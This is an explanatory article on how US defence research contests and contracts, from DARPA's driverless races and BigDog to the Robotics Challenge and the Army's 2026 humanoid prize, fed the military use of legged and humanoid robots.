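# Military use of humanoid and legged robots developed through government research challenges

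## Dual use, prize contests and military signals explained

Four-legged robots are called quadrupeds or robot dogs, while a humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and two legs. Defence agencies have paid for much of the research behind these machines since the 1980s. In the United States, the money has often come through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the defence department's agency for high-risk research. Some of the funding went into public contests with civilian goals such as disaster rescue.

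In 2015 the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a non-profit research institute, came second in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where robots had to work in a mock disaster site. In September 2026 the US Army named IHMC among five winners of a prize competition for military humanoids. Its robot, Alex, has 29 joints, ballistic protection and a control system that mixes AI with human direction, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026). Yet in April of that year, Curry's *Meet 'Alex'* (2026) had introduced it as a disaster-response humanoid. Before the Army's prize, the US Office of Naval Research had also backed IHMC's move from its earlier humanoid, Nadia, to Alex, according to NewsRadio 92.3's *IHMC Recognized for Excellence in Humanoid Robotics* (2025).

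### Dual use and its three routes

Dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes. Nearly all robotics technology fits this definition, so the label is not very informative. For example, a legged robot that can carry a parcel upstairs can also carry a rifle. It is more useful to ask how civilian-looking research reaches an army, which can happen in three ways: an army adopts the same machine, someone reuses its designs and parts, or the people and firms behind it move into military work.

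Adoption is the simplest route: an armed force buys or borrows a robot that a factory or fire brigade already uses. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) reports that a University of Maryland team won DARPA's Triage Challenge, a contest in finding and assessing casualties, in late 2026. The team used drones and Spot, a robot dog that Boston Dynamics sells to industry. Spot was thus a commercial robot doing a defence agency's task, though this is not yet a purchase by an army. Civilians also adopt robots developed for military use. *Robot to the rescue* (2013), by Gill Pratt, who ran DARPA's Robotics Challenge, describes how US companies sent Japan the PackBot and the TALON after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The companies had first developed these portable robots for tactical reconnaissance.

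Reuse does not involve transferring the machine itself. The Reuters reporter Martina (2026) found in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* that the Chinese company Unitree Robotics based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that US military money had helped to produce.

IHMC is an example of movement, as is Torc Robotics, a Virginia firm that helped build the car that came third in DARPA's 2007 driverless race and led one of the software teams in the Robotics Challenge six years later.

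The three routes leave different evidence. An adopted machine leaves purchase records and photographs, while a reused design leaves papers and hardware that engineers can compare. Movement leaves only a career or company history, which is enough to show that somebody could build a military robot, but not that a particular rescue contest contributed to a particular military robot.

Pratt acknowledged this openly. In 2013 he wrote that the contest would produce no lethal or fully autonomous systems but that some of its technology might end up in them, as might technology from robots meant for factories or the care of the elderly. He added that DARPA had tried to be honest about this with teams that were uneasy about defence money. He thought the contest's remote-supervision technology was more immediately useful for surgical robots than for armed drones. Pratt had an interest in defending his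 programme, and DARPA had funded the research for his article, but his point about factory and care robots is hard to fault. Surgery is a less clearly civilian example, because in September 2026 DARPA opened a $3.5 million contest for robots that assist with and perform trauma surgery, in combat as well as in civilian mass-casualty events.

### How a prize differs from a contract

Under an ordinary research contract an agency chooses a firm or university on the strength of a proposal, agrees a plan of work and pays for the work even if the result disappoints. In a challenge, meaning a public contest in which a government agency sets a task and rewards the teams that perform it best, the agency fixes the finish line and leaves the method to the entrants. DARPA's rules for its 2005 race of driverless vehicles put no restriction on how a vehicle touched the ground. Tyres, treads and legs were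 all acceptable, DARPA (2006) told Congress. (Animals on board were not.)

Prize contests also shift much of the cost to the competitors. DARPA barred teams in the 2004 race from using federal money, and from using government-owned equipment unless every team could have it (DARPA, *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report*, 2004). The 43 semi-finalist teams of 2005 had more than a thousand members, who gave up a good deal of their own time. DARPA still paid to run the event, and estimated that it spent $22 million on the Grand Challenge, including the $2 million prize, according to Tweney in *Eyes on the Prize*. The prize was therefore about a tenth of DARPA's spending, and the agency's accounts did not include the much larger cost of all the losing vehicles.

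Every team also had to submit a technical paper on its vehicle, covering sensors, computing and testing, and DARPA published the papers so that teams and other roboticists could learn from one another. DARPA chose to do this, as the prize law requires only a competitive process and a widely advertised call for entries. Open papers help researchers in any country make faster progress.

A contest lets its sponsor compare dozens of approaches on the same ground on the same day, whereas a contractor develops one approach in depth. After the 2004 race, outside experts gave DARPA a list of ideas worth following, including a self-balancing motorcycle, a rotating laser scanner and an efficient path-planning algorithm. Army officials had similar hopes for their humanoid contest. Hepburn (2025), in *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*, wrote that it would assess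 the state of the technology and inform doctrine, training and force structure.

Prizes also reach people whom defence contracts miss. Most participants in a DARPA radio contest of 2013 and 2014 had never worked with the defence department, and DARPA believed that contracts or grants could not have produced that competition, according to a report on federal prizes by the White House science office (OSTP, 2014). DARPA was judging its own method, and an agency can also write contracts with newcomers, but they first have to know how to bid.

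Few later contests paid only for results. Two of DARPA's were contracts that ended in a competition. DARPA gave eleven teams $1 million each before the 2007 race, and in the Robotics Challenge it funded most of the teams and supplied several with a robot.

### The legal basis

In October 1999, Congress authorized the Secretary of Defense, acting through DARPA's director, to award cash prizes for outstanding research, technology and prototypes, provided the work has "the potential for application to the performance of the military missions" of the department. That condition remains in the U.S. Code, under *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*. A rescue robot can meet it without a stated combat use because, as Pratt pointed out, humanitarian assistance and disaster relief is itself a primary mission of the department. DARPA can also hold contests under the America COMPETES Act, a general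 law on federal prizes.

Three later amendments changed what a contest can lead to:

- In 2006 Congress extended the power from DARPA's director to the department's research chief and the acquisition heads of the military departments, so that the Army could run contests of its own.
- In 2017 it removed the expiry date, which it had until then pushed back every few years, allowed prizes other than cash, and provided that a prize contest counts as competitive procedure under procurement law.
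- In 2021 it added procurement contracts to the list of possible prizes.

Together they let a military service go from a public contest to a purchase without a second competition. The department's research chief must approve any contest that awards more than $1 million in cash, a prize worth more than $10 million, or a purely non-cash prize worth more than $10,000.

### The driverless-vehicle contests

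DARPA first used its power to award prizes to develop self-driving vehicles for military use. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2001, Congress had set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. Research vehicles of the time were slow, and DARPA wanted 15 to 20 miles per hour over a useful distance. It chose the Mojave Desert for the contest because the terrain resembled what US forces met in the Middle East.

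The first Grand Challenge, on March 13, 2004, offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cover 142 miles in under ten hours without a driver or remote operator. DARPA received 106 applications. Fifteen vehicles qualified, and two of those withdrew before the start. The best one, from a Pittsburgh team, traveled 7.4 miles before it veered off a switchback and got stuck on a bank of earth. Another flipped on its first right-angled turn. DARPA awarded no prize and announced a second race for $2 million.

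Applications rose to 195, 160 of them from new teams. On October 8, 2005, five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's car won at an average of 19.1 miles per hour. All but two of the 23 finalists went farther than the best vehicle of the year before. The best distance rose from 7 miles to 132 in nineteen months, a large jump. The courses differed, so distance is only a rough measure of progress, and nobody ran a contract programme of the same size for comparison.

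The third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, was held in a mock town, where the vehicles had to obey traffic law, merge and give way to one another. A team led by Carnegie Mellon University won the $2 million first prize.

By 2013 Pratt described the whole series as a way to make supply convoys less vulnerable to roadside bombs. The contests had a civilian use before a military one. Carmakers were already drawing on them for driver assistance, he wrote, while unmanned military convoys "may soon" save soldiers' lives. Congress's deadline was two years away.

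### Legs, hands and wheels

Wheels need a continuous path and struggle with steps close to their own radius. Legs need only a series of footholds, so a walking robot can climb stairs, cross rubble and step over gaps. Robot dogs share this advantage. The separate argument for a human shape is that door handles, ladders, valves, driver's seats and power tools suit a human-sized body with hands, and an army would prefer not to rebuild a building or vehicle before sending a robot into it. The tasks in the Robotics Challenge followed this logic: drive a utility vehicle and get out, clear rubble from a doorway, open the door, climb a ladder, cut through a wall, close a valve and connect a fire hose. The Army is considering humanoids for reconnaissance, ordnance disposal and logistics, according to *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima’s Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026).

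One of the two arguments can apply to a machine when the other does not. The Alex that Curry described in April 2026 had no legs; IHMC had put its effort into manipulation, perception and remote control.

In *Przyszłość wojny właśnie dostała nogi. Armia USA wybrała robota-żołnierza do najgorszych misji*, the Polish technology writer Łysoń (2026) raises the objection that an army can mount a weapon on a far less complicated platform than a legged robot. Wheels are simpler than legs, tracks are tougher, and drones can fly over stairs. For these reasons, military robotics went mainly into unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats, and Łysoń had not expected a military humanoid to become real equipment. A robot dog typically needs twelve motors in its legs, while a wheeled robot can work with two or four and doesn't fall over when the power fails.

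Prices tentatively support the same conclusion. WBUR (2018) reported that the US Army was about to buy 3,000 backpack-sized robots for bomb disposal and scouting for almost half a billion dollars, or roughly $160,000 each. The robots in the Robotics Challenge cost up to several million dollars apiece. But those were hand-built prototypes from 2013, while the Army was ordering production models, so the gap reflects the maturity of the two kinds of machine more than the use of legs.

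Complexity is a stronger argument against legged robots than energy use, because it raises their price and leads to breakdowns. US Army researchers found that one relation between power, mass and speed describes animals and ground robots alike, whether the robots have legs, wheels or tracks, according to Robotics 24/7. If that holds, legged robots need not use more power than other ground robots of the same weight and speed. Teams in DARPA's underground contest of 2018 to 2021 often sent in both kinds, using walking robots for stairs and rubble and wheeled or tracked machines to carry heavy loads and big batteries.

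### Teleoperation and autonomy

Teleoperation is full or partial remote control of a robot by a person. Autonomy is the share of the work that the robot's own software does without a command. Most systems combine the two, and they differ in whether the person specifies each joint movement, each small task, or only the goal.

DARPA's challenges have required very different degrees of autonomy. In the desert races, the vehicles had to drive themselves at all times, and the only human control was an emergency stop operated by DARPA staff. In the Robotics Challenge, every robot had human supervisors, who were out of sight of the machine and linked to it by radio or network. Pratt called this supervised autonomy, in which an operator would send a command such as "turn the valve clockwise" and the robot would carry it out without further contact. For the first physical trials, he expected the operators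 to do most of the interpreting of the scene, from compressed sensor images, and the robots to move about as well as a one-year-old child.

DARPA also degraded the communications on purpose, because steel, concrete and overloaded networks cut links in a real disaster. Enemy radio jamming creates much the same conditions, so soldiers could also use what teams learned about getting a robot through a doorway on a bad link.

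It is hard to judge any claim about a robot without knowing how much a person is controlling it. Film of a humanoid opening a door rarely shows whether someone is operating it from off camera. The Army's term for Alex, "hybrid autonomy", does not specify how the work is divided between the robot and its operator.

### Signals

Contests and demonstrations have audiences beyond the teams. More than 330 accredited media representatives, including some from abroad, attended DARPA's 2004 race and its qualifying rounds, and the agency's websites received 45 million hits from about 140 countries in one week. DARPA said one of its hopes for the 2005 race was that a success "could shift perceptions" among engineers and military users. Foreign governments can also watch. A signal is an action that an actor takes at least partly to change what others believe about its abilities or intentions. A costly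 signal conveys information because a weaker or less determined actor would not find it worth sending.

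## Military funding of the first walking robots, 1980s to 2012

DARPA funded walking robots through ordinary contracts for more than thirty years before it made them the subject of a public contest in 2012. The reasoning hardly changed in that time. Wheeled and tracked vehicles can reach only about half of the world's land, and animals on foot can reach far more. Marc Raibert, the engineer who later founded Boston Dynamics, made this case in *Legged Robots* (Raibert, 1986) and expected legged vehicles to be useful in industry, farming and war.

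In the early 1980s, DARPA funded two groups that took opposite approaches to balance. Engineers at Ohio State University built a heavy vehicle that kept enough feet on the ground to avoid tipping, while Marc Raibert's group built light machines that had to keep moving to stay upright.

### The Adaptive Suspension Vehicle

In the 1960s General Electric built a walking truck whose driver moved each of its four legs with one of his own limbs. Its designer needed about 20 hours of practice to handle it well. The rider of Ohio State's later Adaptive Suspension Vehicle steered with a joystick, while computers placed each of its six feet. It was meant to carry cargo for industry and the armed forces over rough, mountainous, icy or muddy ground, according to Ohio State University Libraries.

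*An Experimental Study of an Ultra-Mobile Vehicle for Off-Road Transportation* (McGhee and Waldron, 1984) reports that the DARPA contract began on October 1, 1981, as a three-year project. Work continued for most of the decade. The university's archivists put the cost at $5 million, but *The US Army Spent Millions Developing Giant, Six-Legged Walking Trucks* (Holderith, 2020) reports that DARPA paid about $1 million a year until the programme ended in 1990, which would total more than $5 million.

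The vehicle relied on static balance, always keeping its centre of mass above the polygon formed by the feet on the ground. Static balance is safe but slow. In laboratory tests with a smaller six-legged robot, the best stepping pattern for large obstacles kept at least five of its feet on the ground at all times. In the same tests, ultrasonic sensors on the legs measured foot clearance accurately over a tiled floor and wooden blocks, but became unreliable on natural ground once the stones were as large as the sound's wavelength, about 9 millimetres.

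The full-sized vehicle took its first steps in December 1985, according to the online profile *Adaptive Suspension Vehicle*. It was 17 feet long, weighed about three tons and could cross a nine-foot ditch. Holderith gives a top speed of 8 miles per hour and a sustained payload of 485 pounds, only about a twelfth of the vehicle's weight. These may be design figures rather than test results.

DARPA began to lose interest in the Adaptive Suspension Vehicle after trouble in cold-weather tests. The team then entered a NASA competition for an autonomous rover, lost, and turned to logging. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Suspension Vehicle*, by Stuart, Aust and colleagues, describes field trials of the vehicle as a carrier for tree-felling equipment. These trials were an attempt to find a civilian use for the DARPA-funded machine, which no army adopted.

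### Raibert's hopping machines

Marc Raibert got his first DARPA funding by carrying the skeleton of a one-legged robot into the agency's offices in a suitcase. A programme manager, Craig Fields, sent him $250,000 in 1980, he recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert*. His Leg Laboratory was based at Carnegie Mellon University until 1986 and then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). DARPA contracts and a grant from the private System Development Foundation supported it, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for some of the later work.

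The laboratory's reports to DARPA gave two purposes: to make useful legged vehicles possible and to understand how animals move. Raibert's motive was closer to the second. He said on the podcast that at the time he was not thinking about practical machines at all, and mostly wanted to make progress and impress his colleagues.

One leg was a way to simplify the problem. A robot with several legs has to decide which to move next, whereas a hopping robot has to do nothing except balance. The machine had a body, a springy leg that could change length, and a hip joint. Its control system had three parts, each of which treated the side effects of the others as small disturbances:

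- *Height.* The robot bounces on its leg spring like a pogo stick. On each bounce the leg adds a thrust to replace the energy lost, and the hops settle at the height where thrust and losses balance.
- *Foot placement.* While the robot is in the air, it swings its leg to choose where the foot will land. This sets the forward speed.
- *Body attitude.* While the foot is on the ground, a motor at the hip twists the body back towards upright. The twist is proportional to how far the body leans and how fast it is turning. In the air there is no ground to push against, so the correction has to wait for the landing.

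The rule for foot placement is short, and Raibert, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion*, give it as:

x = vT/2 + k(v − v_d)

Here x is how far ahead of the body's centre of mass the foot should land, v is the forward speed, v_d is the desired speed, T is the time the foot will spend on the ground, and k is a constant the engineers tune. The robot cannot measure T in advance, so it uses the duration of the previous step.

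The term vT/2 keeps the speed steady. The body travels a distance vT while the foot is down. If the foot lands at the midpoint of that distance, the body spends half the time behind the foot, which slows it, and half in front, which speeds it up by the same amount. Raibert's group called this midpoint the neutral point. The term k(v − v_d) shifts the foot away from the neutral point to change the speed.

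Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second, each contact lasts 0.2 seconds, and k is 0.1 seconds (an illustrative value). To hold its speed, the robot puts its foot at the neutral point, which is 2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.2 metres ahead of the body. To reach 2.5 metres per second, it adds 0.1 × (2 − 2.5) = −0.05 metres and lands the foot 0.15 metres ahead. The body passes over the foot early, tips forward for most of the contact, and leaves the ground moving faster. To slow to 1.5 metres per second, the robot lands the foot 0.25 metres ahead, which brakes the body.

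The same rule also corrects for a push, so the robot needs no separate program to recover from one. If a push makes a robot that is hopping on the spot drift at 0.5 metres per second, the neutral point is 0.05 metres ahead and the correction adds another 0.05. The foot therefore lands 0.1 metres ahead, which slows the drift.

The method needed little change to work on machines with more legs. A running biped has one foot down at a time, so the same rules apply to whichever leg is on the ground. A trotting quadruped moves its diagonal pairs of legs together, and the group programmed each pair to act as a single "virtual leg". The one-legged machine ran at 2.6 miles per hour in 1982 on a rig that kept it in one plane, and a free-standing version reached 4.8 miles per hour the next year. The quadruped trotted in 1984. By 1988 a biped, also confined to a plane, had reached 13.1 miles per hour,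 climbed a few stairs and done flips.

These robots could not work outdoors because they relied on hoses from a pump in the room and on a large computer next door for their calculations. Some early advances came from Japanese projects without DARPA's backing. Raibert credited Miura and Shimoyama with building the first walking machine that really balanced actively, and Matsuoka with building the first that ran.

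### BigDog

Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as a simulation company. Its products included a trainer for surgeons to practise stitching blood vessels, but nobody would pay for it. The company returned to legged robots when Sony hired it to make the robot dog Aibo run. Military funding then made legged robots its main business. Scientific American's *Leggy "BigDog" Robot Set to Step Up for the Military* reported that DARPA opened a programme on biologically inspired robots in 2002. Raibert recalled that DARPA received 42 proposals and funded three, including BigDog.

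BigDog was meant to carry soldiers' equipment over ground too rough for vehicles. DARPA was the main sponsor, and the Marine Corps and the Army provided additional money, according to *BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quaduped Robot* by Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues. The paper gives no sum. It also discusses future robots that would do chores and provide care in people's homes.

BigDog weighed 109 kilograms and carried its own computer and a 15-horsepower petrol engine, which drove its hydraulic legs. It trotted at 1.6 metres per second, briefly exceeded 3.1 while bounding in the laboratory, and climbed a 35-degree slope of loose stones. Its longest continuous run was a 10-kilometre hike that took two and a half hours. It once carried 154 kilograms on flat ground, or 1.4 times its own weight. Its typical load was 50 kilograms, nearly half its weight, compared with a twelfth for the Ohio State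 vehicle.

BigDog kept the three-part control and the virtual legs. To handle rough ground, it also sensed through its joints when each foot touched down, shared the load among its legs, and leaned into slopes. A person still steered the robot. DARPA's test took place on a particular trail at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, where the robot relied entirely on a skilled operator walking with it to see the way.

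### LittleDog and Learning Locomotion

In 2005, DARPA funded a smaller quadruped, LittleDog, for research on software that would choose footholds on its own. The agency's Learning Locomotion programme gave the same robot to six US teams, including IHMC, which was among the winners of the Army's humanoid prize two decades later.

The military's interest in walking robots concerned urban rubble, rock falls and fallen logs, which slow soldiers on foot only a little, according to USC Viterbi, the engineering school of the University of Southern California. The target in DARPA's tests was 7.2 centimetres per second, or about 260 metres an hour, over six sets of obstacles. Of the four competing programs, only USC's kept up that speed in five of the six runs.

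This DARPA program was contract research with some features of a contest. Every team had identical hardware, so differences in speed reflected the software. In a race between home-built vehicles, the effects of hardware and software cannot be separated. *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs* (2007) explains that DARPA also tested often and had the teams share methods, so they could drop approaches that had failed for others. The tests were less realistic, however, because a robot small enough to hand out in quantity cannot carry a soldier's pack.

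### LS3 and the Marines' decision

In 2010 DARPA gave Boston Dynamics a two-and-a-half-year, $32 million contract to develop BigDog into the Legged Squad Support System, or LS3. The robot was to carry at least 400 pounds and follow troops on foot without a driver. A second contract of almost $10 million followed in 2013. LS3 easily met the load target. Raibert said that one of the two robots once carried the other, a load of about a thousand pounds.

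The Marine Corps, DARPA's partner in the project, seemed interested. Its commandant watched a demonstration in 2012 and said the machine was getting close to something Marines might use. In the summer of 2014, Marines took it on patrols during a large exercise in the Pacific. Seck (2015) reported in *Marine Corps Shelves Futuristic Robo-Mule Due to Noise Concerns* that by the end of 2015 it was in storage and no further experiments were planned.

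The Marines' main complaint was noise. Kyle Olson, a spokesman for the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, said they had seen "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". Boston Dynamics had already compared BigDog's sound to a motorcycle's and planned a muffler and a quieter engine, and the 2013 contract paid for a quieter power supply. The Marines also had no clear way to repair such a large robot if it broke in the field, or to fit it into an ordinary patrol.

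With the last of the contract money, the team built Spot, a battery-powered quadruped that Marines tried out in the woods at Quantico in September 2015. Spot was much quieter than LS3, but it could carry only about 40 pounds, a tenth of LS3's load and not enough for a pack. It also could not find its own way as LS3 could, so it needed an operator to drive it. Captain James Pineiro of the Warfighting Lab thought it might suit reconnaissance, but said it was "completely controller-driven".

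The Marine Corps did not buy the robots, despite about $42 million in spending and the commandant's praise. Lab officials said the Corps had learned a good deal about autonomy, a fair return on research but hard to measure. The decision concerned only the machines of 2015. Batteries and software have improved since, and neither of the two Marine Corps officials rejected legged robots in general.

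The form of the Spot that Boston Dynamics now sells to industry came from a civilian request. Google had bought the company, and Raibert said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, asked for a robot of about 60 pounds that would not intimidate people at home. Military contracts had paid for much of the engineering that made the robot possible.

### PETMAN

The Army's interest in a humanoid began with the need to test suits that protect soldiers against chemical weapons. Testers cannot expose people to nerve agents to find out whether a suit leaks when its wearer bends or runs. Earlier test mannequins could make only a few movements and had to be held up by a support. The Army wanted one that would balance on its own, move like a soldier, and sweat. It named the project the Protection Ensemble Test Mannequin, or PETMAN.

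The defence department first asked the National Research Council whether such a robot was possible. The council's committee concluded in *Soldier Protective Clothing and Equipment* (2008) that most of the requirements could be met individually, but not all of them together. It advised the department to rank its requirements and to use other tests alongside the robot.

Boston Dynamics took on the PETMAN project with partners that included Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Marcott's *MIT Spinoff Releases Footage of Biped Robot* gives a schedule of 13 months for design and 17 for building, installation and validation, with delivery in 2011. It also notes that PETMAN shared parts of its mechanical design and control with BigDog. The finished robot walked, squatted and did calisthenics while it regulated temperature, humidity and sweat inside its protective suit. Cowing's *PETMAN* (2013) reports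 that the robot had appeared publicly in the suit and that Boston Dynamics had delivered it to the Army's test site for validation.

PETMAN was a military robot with a purely protective purpose. It was also the most capable humanoid body that a US defence agency had paid for, and according to Army Technology, Raibert soon suggested that such a robot could enter places like the damaged Fukushima reactors. In 2012 DARPA hired Boston Dynamics to turn the design into Atlas, the humanoid it would supply to several teams in its rescue contest. Atlas did not need the sweating skin for the contest, but it kept the human proportions, hydraulic joints and power cable, and gained hands and a head with cameras and a laser scanner.

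In February 2025, an Army contracting office awarded $1.7 million for a different robotic mannequin, the Porton Man, to test protective gear at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah (Zierow, 2025, *Porton Man Robotic Test System*). PETMAN's design was used for longer in the rescue contest than in the laboratory suit testing for which it was funded.

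## The DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2012 to 2015

Boston Dynamics built the humanoid Atlas for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a rescue contest that ran in three rounds from 2013 to 2015. A South Korean team won the contest.

### Fukushima

On March 12, 2011, the day after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, workers entered the dark reactor buildings to vent hydrogen by hand. They had to turn back when they reached their radiation limits. The hydrogen kept building up and fuelled explosions in the days that followed.

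Pratt recalled that DARPA staff contacted researchers who had designed robots for the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents. They also estimated that the American robots on their way to Japan would survive the radiation for at least several hours in all but the closest encounters with reactor fuel. But plant staff needed weeks to learn to operate the machines, and by then the robots could do little more than survey the damage and measure radiation.

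Before the contest's second round, DARPA wrote in *DRC Trials 2013 Countdown* (2013) that sufficiently advanced robots, had they been on hand, might have turned the valve and averted the disaster. By Pratt's account, weeks of training kept the robots from being used in time. A robot with better hands would have been delayed just as long if it had arrived from abroad with unfamiliar controls. DARPA therefore wanted controls that people could learn with little training. Pratt also wanted much cheaper robots, so that a plant could own one before an accident.

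### What DARPA wrote about military missions

DARPA (2012) issued its call for proposals that April. The primary goal was a ground robot that could carry out complex tasks in "dangerous, degraded, human-engineered environments", using the tools and vehicles that people had left there. DARPA justified this goal by citing the defence department's strategic plan, under which the armed forces conduct humanitarian and disaster relief operations. It also cited the world's need to withstand natural disasters and industrial accidents, and the need to protect infrastructure against terrorism.

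The eight steps of the example scenario were nearly the same as the tasks that teams faced in 2013, except that in the scenario the robot had to replace a part, such as a cooling pump, instead of connecting a fire hose. None involved a weapon or an opponent. The robot did not have to look human as long as it could work with human operators, surroundings and tools.

Reviewers judged proposals on four criteria. The least important was a proposal's contribution to DARPA's mission, which the agency defined as maintaining the technological superiority of the US military and preventing technological surprise. The description of this criterion did not include any military job for a rescue robot.

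The launch announcement, which SpaceNews carried, tied the prize to the Defense Department's "disaster recovery mission". In it, DARPA's acting director, Kaigham Gabriel, said that robots had to improve physical protection or productivity to be useful to the department. That requirement applies to bomb-disposal robots as well as robots that close valves.

DARPA also expected that universities could meet the programme's goals through fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish and share. The teams' methods would therefore be public, and others could learn from them.

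### Four tracks and the budget

DARPA let teams enter in four ways, so that a group without a robot, or without DARPA's money, could still compete.

| Track | What the team developed | DARPA's planned support at the start |
|---|---|---|
| A | Robot and software | Up to $3 million each for up to five teams |
| B | Software only | Up to $375,000 each for up to twelve teams |
| C | Software only | Free cloud computing for up to 100 teams, no money |
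| D | Robot and software | None |

After a virtual round, the six best software teams from tracks B and C would each receive an Atlas robot and up to $750,000. After the first physical round, the eight best teams overall would each receive up to $1 million. The winner of the final would receive $2 million.

These maximums add up to $34 million, DARPA's stated ceiling for its awards. That figure excluded the cost of the robots, the simulator and the events. Boston Dynamics alone received a contract of about $10.9 million to build the robots. By the end DARPA had spent around $95 million, according to Defense One's *Will DARPA's Disaster Robots Ever Go to War?*, while Roll Call's *Military Robotics Competition Raises Questions on War Applications* quoted a Washington Post report that put the total at nearly $100 million.

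DARPA later added prizes for second and third place, bringing the total to $3.5 million. That was about 4 percent of its spending on the challenge, compared with about 10 percent for the 2005 driverless vehicle race. Defense One remarked that even the first prize might not cover the winner's insurance, let alone the cost of developing its robot.

### The virtual round and the Trials

More than 100 teams and individuals signed up for the Virtual Robotics Challenge of June 2013. Each operated the same simulated robot in three tasks: driving, crossing rough ground and connecting a fire hose. DARPA had planned to supply six robots, according to its *VRC Rules*. Members of the ten best teams regrouped into seven, each of which either received an Atlas or bought one. The seven included IHMC, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Lockheed Martin and a group from the University of Hong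 Kong.

The second round, the Trials, took place at a speedway near Miami on December 20 and 21, 2013. Sixteen teams attempted eight separate tasks, with 30 minutes for each. The robots had power cords, and safety lines to catch them if they fell. Before the event, Pratt said he would be thrilled if a single team scored half of the 32 available points.

Eighteen months before the final, SCHAFT, a Tokyo company, led with 27 points and had the best result in four of the eight tasks. IHMC followed with 20, Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue with 18 and MIT with 16. KAIST, the South Korean university that went on to win the final, scored only 8.

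Soon after Google bought it, SCHAFT gave up its DARPA funding, which went to other teams. It then withdrew to work on its first commercial product, so the strongest robot of 2013 did not take part in the harder 2015 test. Google also bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013, so one civilian company briefly owned both the best robot in the Trials and the maker of the standard robot.

### The Finals

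The last round was on June 5 and 6, 2015, at a fairground in Pomona, California. Robots could no longer use power cords, safety lines or wired connections. Teams had about an hour for the whole course, compared with four hours at the Trials. A year earlier, DARPA had announced that people could not help a robot that fell or got stuck, but at the event it allowed a "reset", in which people physically rescued the robot, and many teams needed one.

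The tasks came in sequence, as Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues (2018), in *NimbRo Rescue*, list them:

1. Drive a vehicle to the site.
2. Get out of the vehicle.
3. Open a door and go through.
4. Turn a valve.
5. Cut a hole in a piece of drywall with a power tool.
6. Carry out a surprise task, which involved a switch or a plug.
7. Cross rough terrain or get through a field of debris.
8. Climb some stairs.

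Each task was worth one point, and time decided ties. Every team had one run on each day, and its better run counted.

DARPA degraded the link between robot and operator for the tasks inside the building. A narrow channel stayed open throughout at 9,600 bits per second, a rate at which a 100-kilobyte photograph would take about 83 seconds to arrive. A much faster channel carried images and laser scans, but with long interruptions, so teams received full updates only about every 30 seconds. David Kortenkamp of the Texas firm TRACLabs told Defense One that the organisers wanted to make sure nobody was "back there with a joystick".

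Schwarz and colleagues, who came fourth with a four-legged robot on wheels, designed their controls to send small, urgent data over the slow channel and larger data over the fast one. Their operator wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model built from the robot's laser scans, and controlled the robot's arms by moving two hand-held trackers. The headset and trackers were consumer products.

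The leading results were as follows:

| Team | Score out of 8 | Time (min:s) | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 8 | 44:28 | Humanoid with wheels at its knees and ankles |
| IHMC | 8 | 50:26 | Atlas |
| Tartan Rescue | 8 | 55:15 | Four limbs with tracks |
| NimbRo Rescue | 7 | 34:00 | Four legs ending in wheels, two arms |
| RoboSimian | 7 | 47:59 | Four identical limbs, plus wheels |
| MIT | 7 | 50:25 | Atlas |
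| WPI-CMU | 7 | 56:06 | Atlas |

KAIST won $2 million, IHMC $1 million and Tartan Rescue $500,000. KAIST had competed without DARPA funding. Of the 23 teams, 13 scored four points or fewer, and four of those scored none.

Four of the five best teams combined legs or other limbs with wheels or tracks. KAIST's robot walked when it had to and otherwise knelt and rolled. Most of the course was flat, which favoured wheels, and the rules let a robot push through loose debris instead of stepping over tilted blocks. NimbRo and RoboSimian skipped both the stairs and the blocks. The result is good evidence for mixed designs on a mostly flat site, but weaker evidence about a collapsed building, where the flat floor may be gone.

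Seven teams used Atlas and scored 8, 7, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 0. Their robots were nominally the same, as in the LittleDog programme, so most of the difference in scores came from software, operators and breakdowns.

### Falls and operator errors

The contest became best known for videos of robots falling over. The one by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum drew 1.4 million views in a month, ten times as many as DARPA's own. To find out why the robots fell, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, asked the teams for accounts of what had gone wrong and compared these with the videos. The teams gave their accounts voluntarily, and the researchers had themselves competed, on the joint team of Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon (WPI-CMU).

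Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Wheeled and tracked machines fell or nearly fell too, which surprised the researchers. All the top six teams reported a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.

Speed and lack of autonomy were less convincing explanations. Atkeson and colleagues found no robot that moved fast enough to lose its balance from speed alone, though operators made mistakes under time pressure. The operators of Carnegie Mellon's second team, Tartan Rescue, were trying for a good time, and their supposedly stable tracked robot, CHIMP, fell while the two-legged Atlas of WPI-CMU did not. The Japanese press blamed the weak results of Japan's teams on a lack of autonomy, but the accounts showed much the same mixture of human and machine control across the teams, particularly among the best Atlas teams.

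In the usual division of work, an operator marked the valve or drill in a camera image, the software worked out its exact position and size, and the robot carried out a stored plan for that task. The software also planned footsteps, which the operator could correct, and kept the robot balanced. No robot worked from an order such as "turn valve 204 counterclockwise 360 degrees", which would have required it to find the right valve and choose a method.

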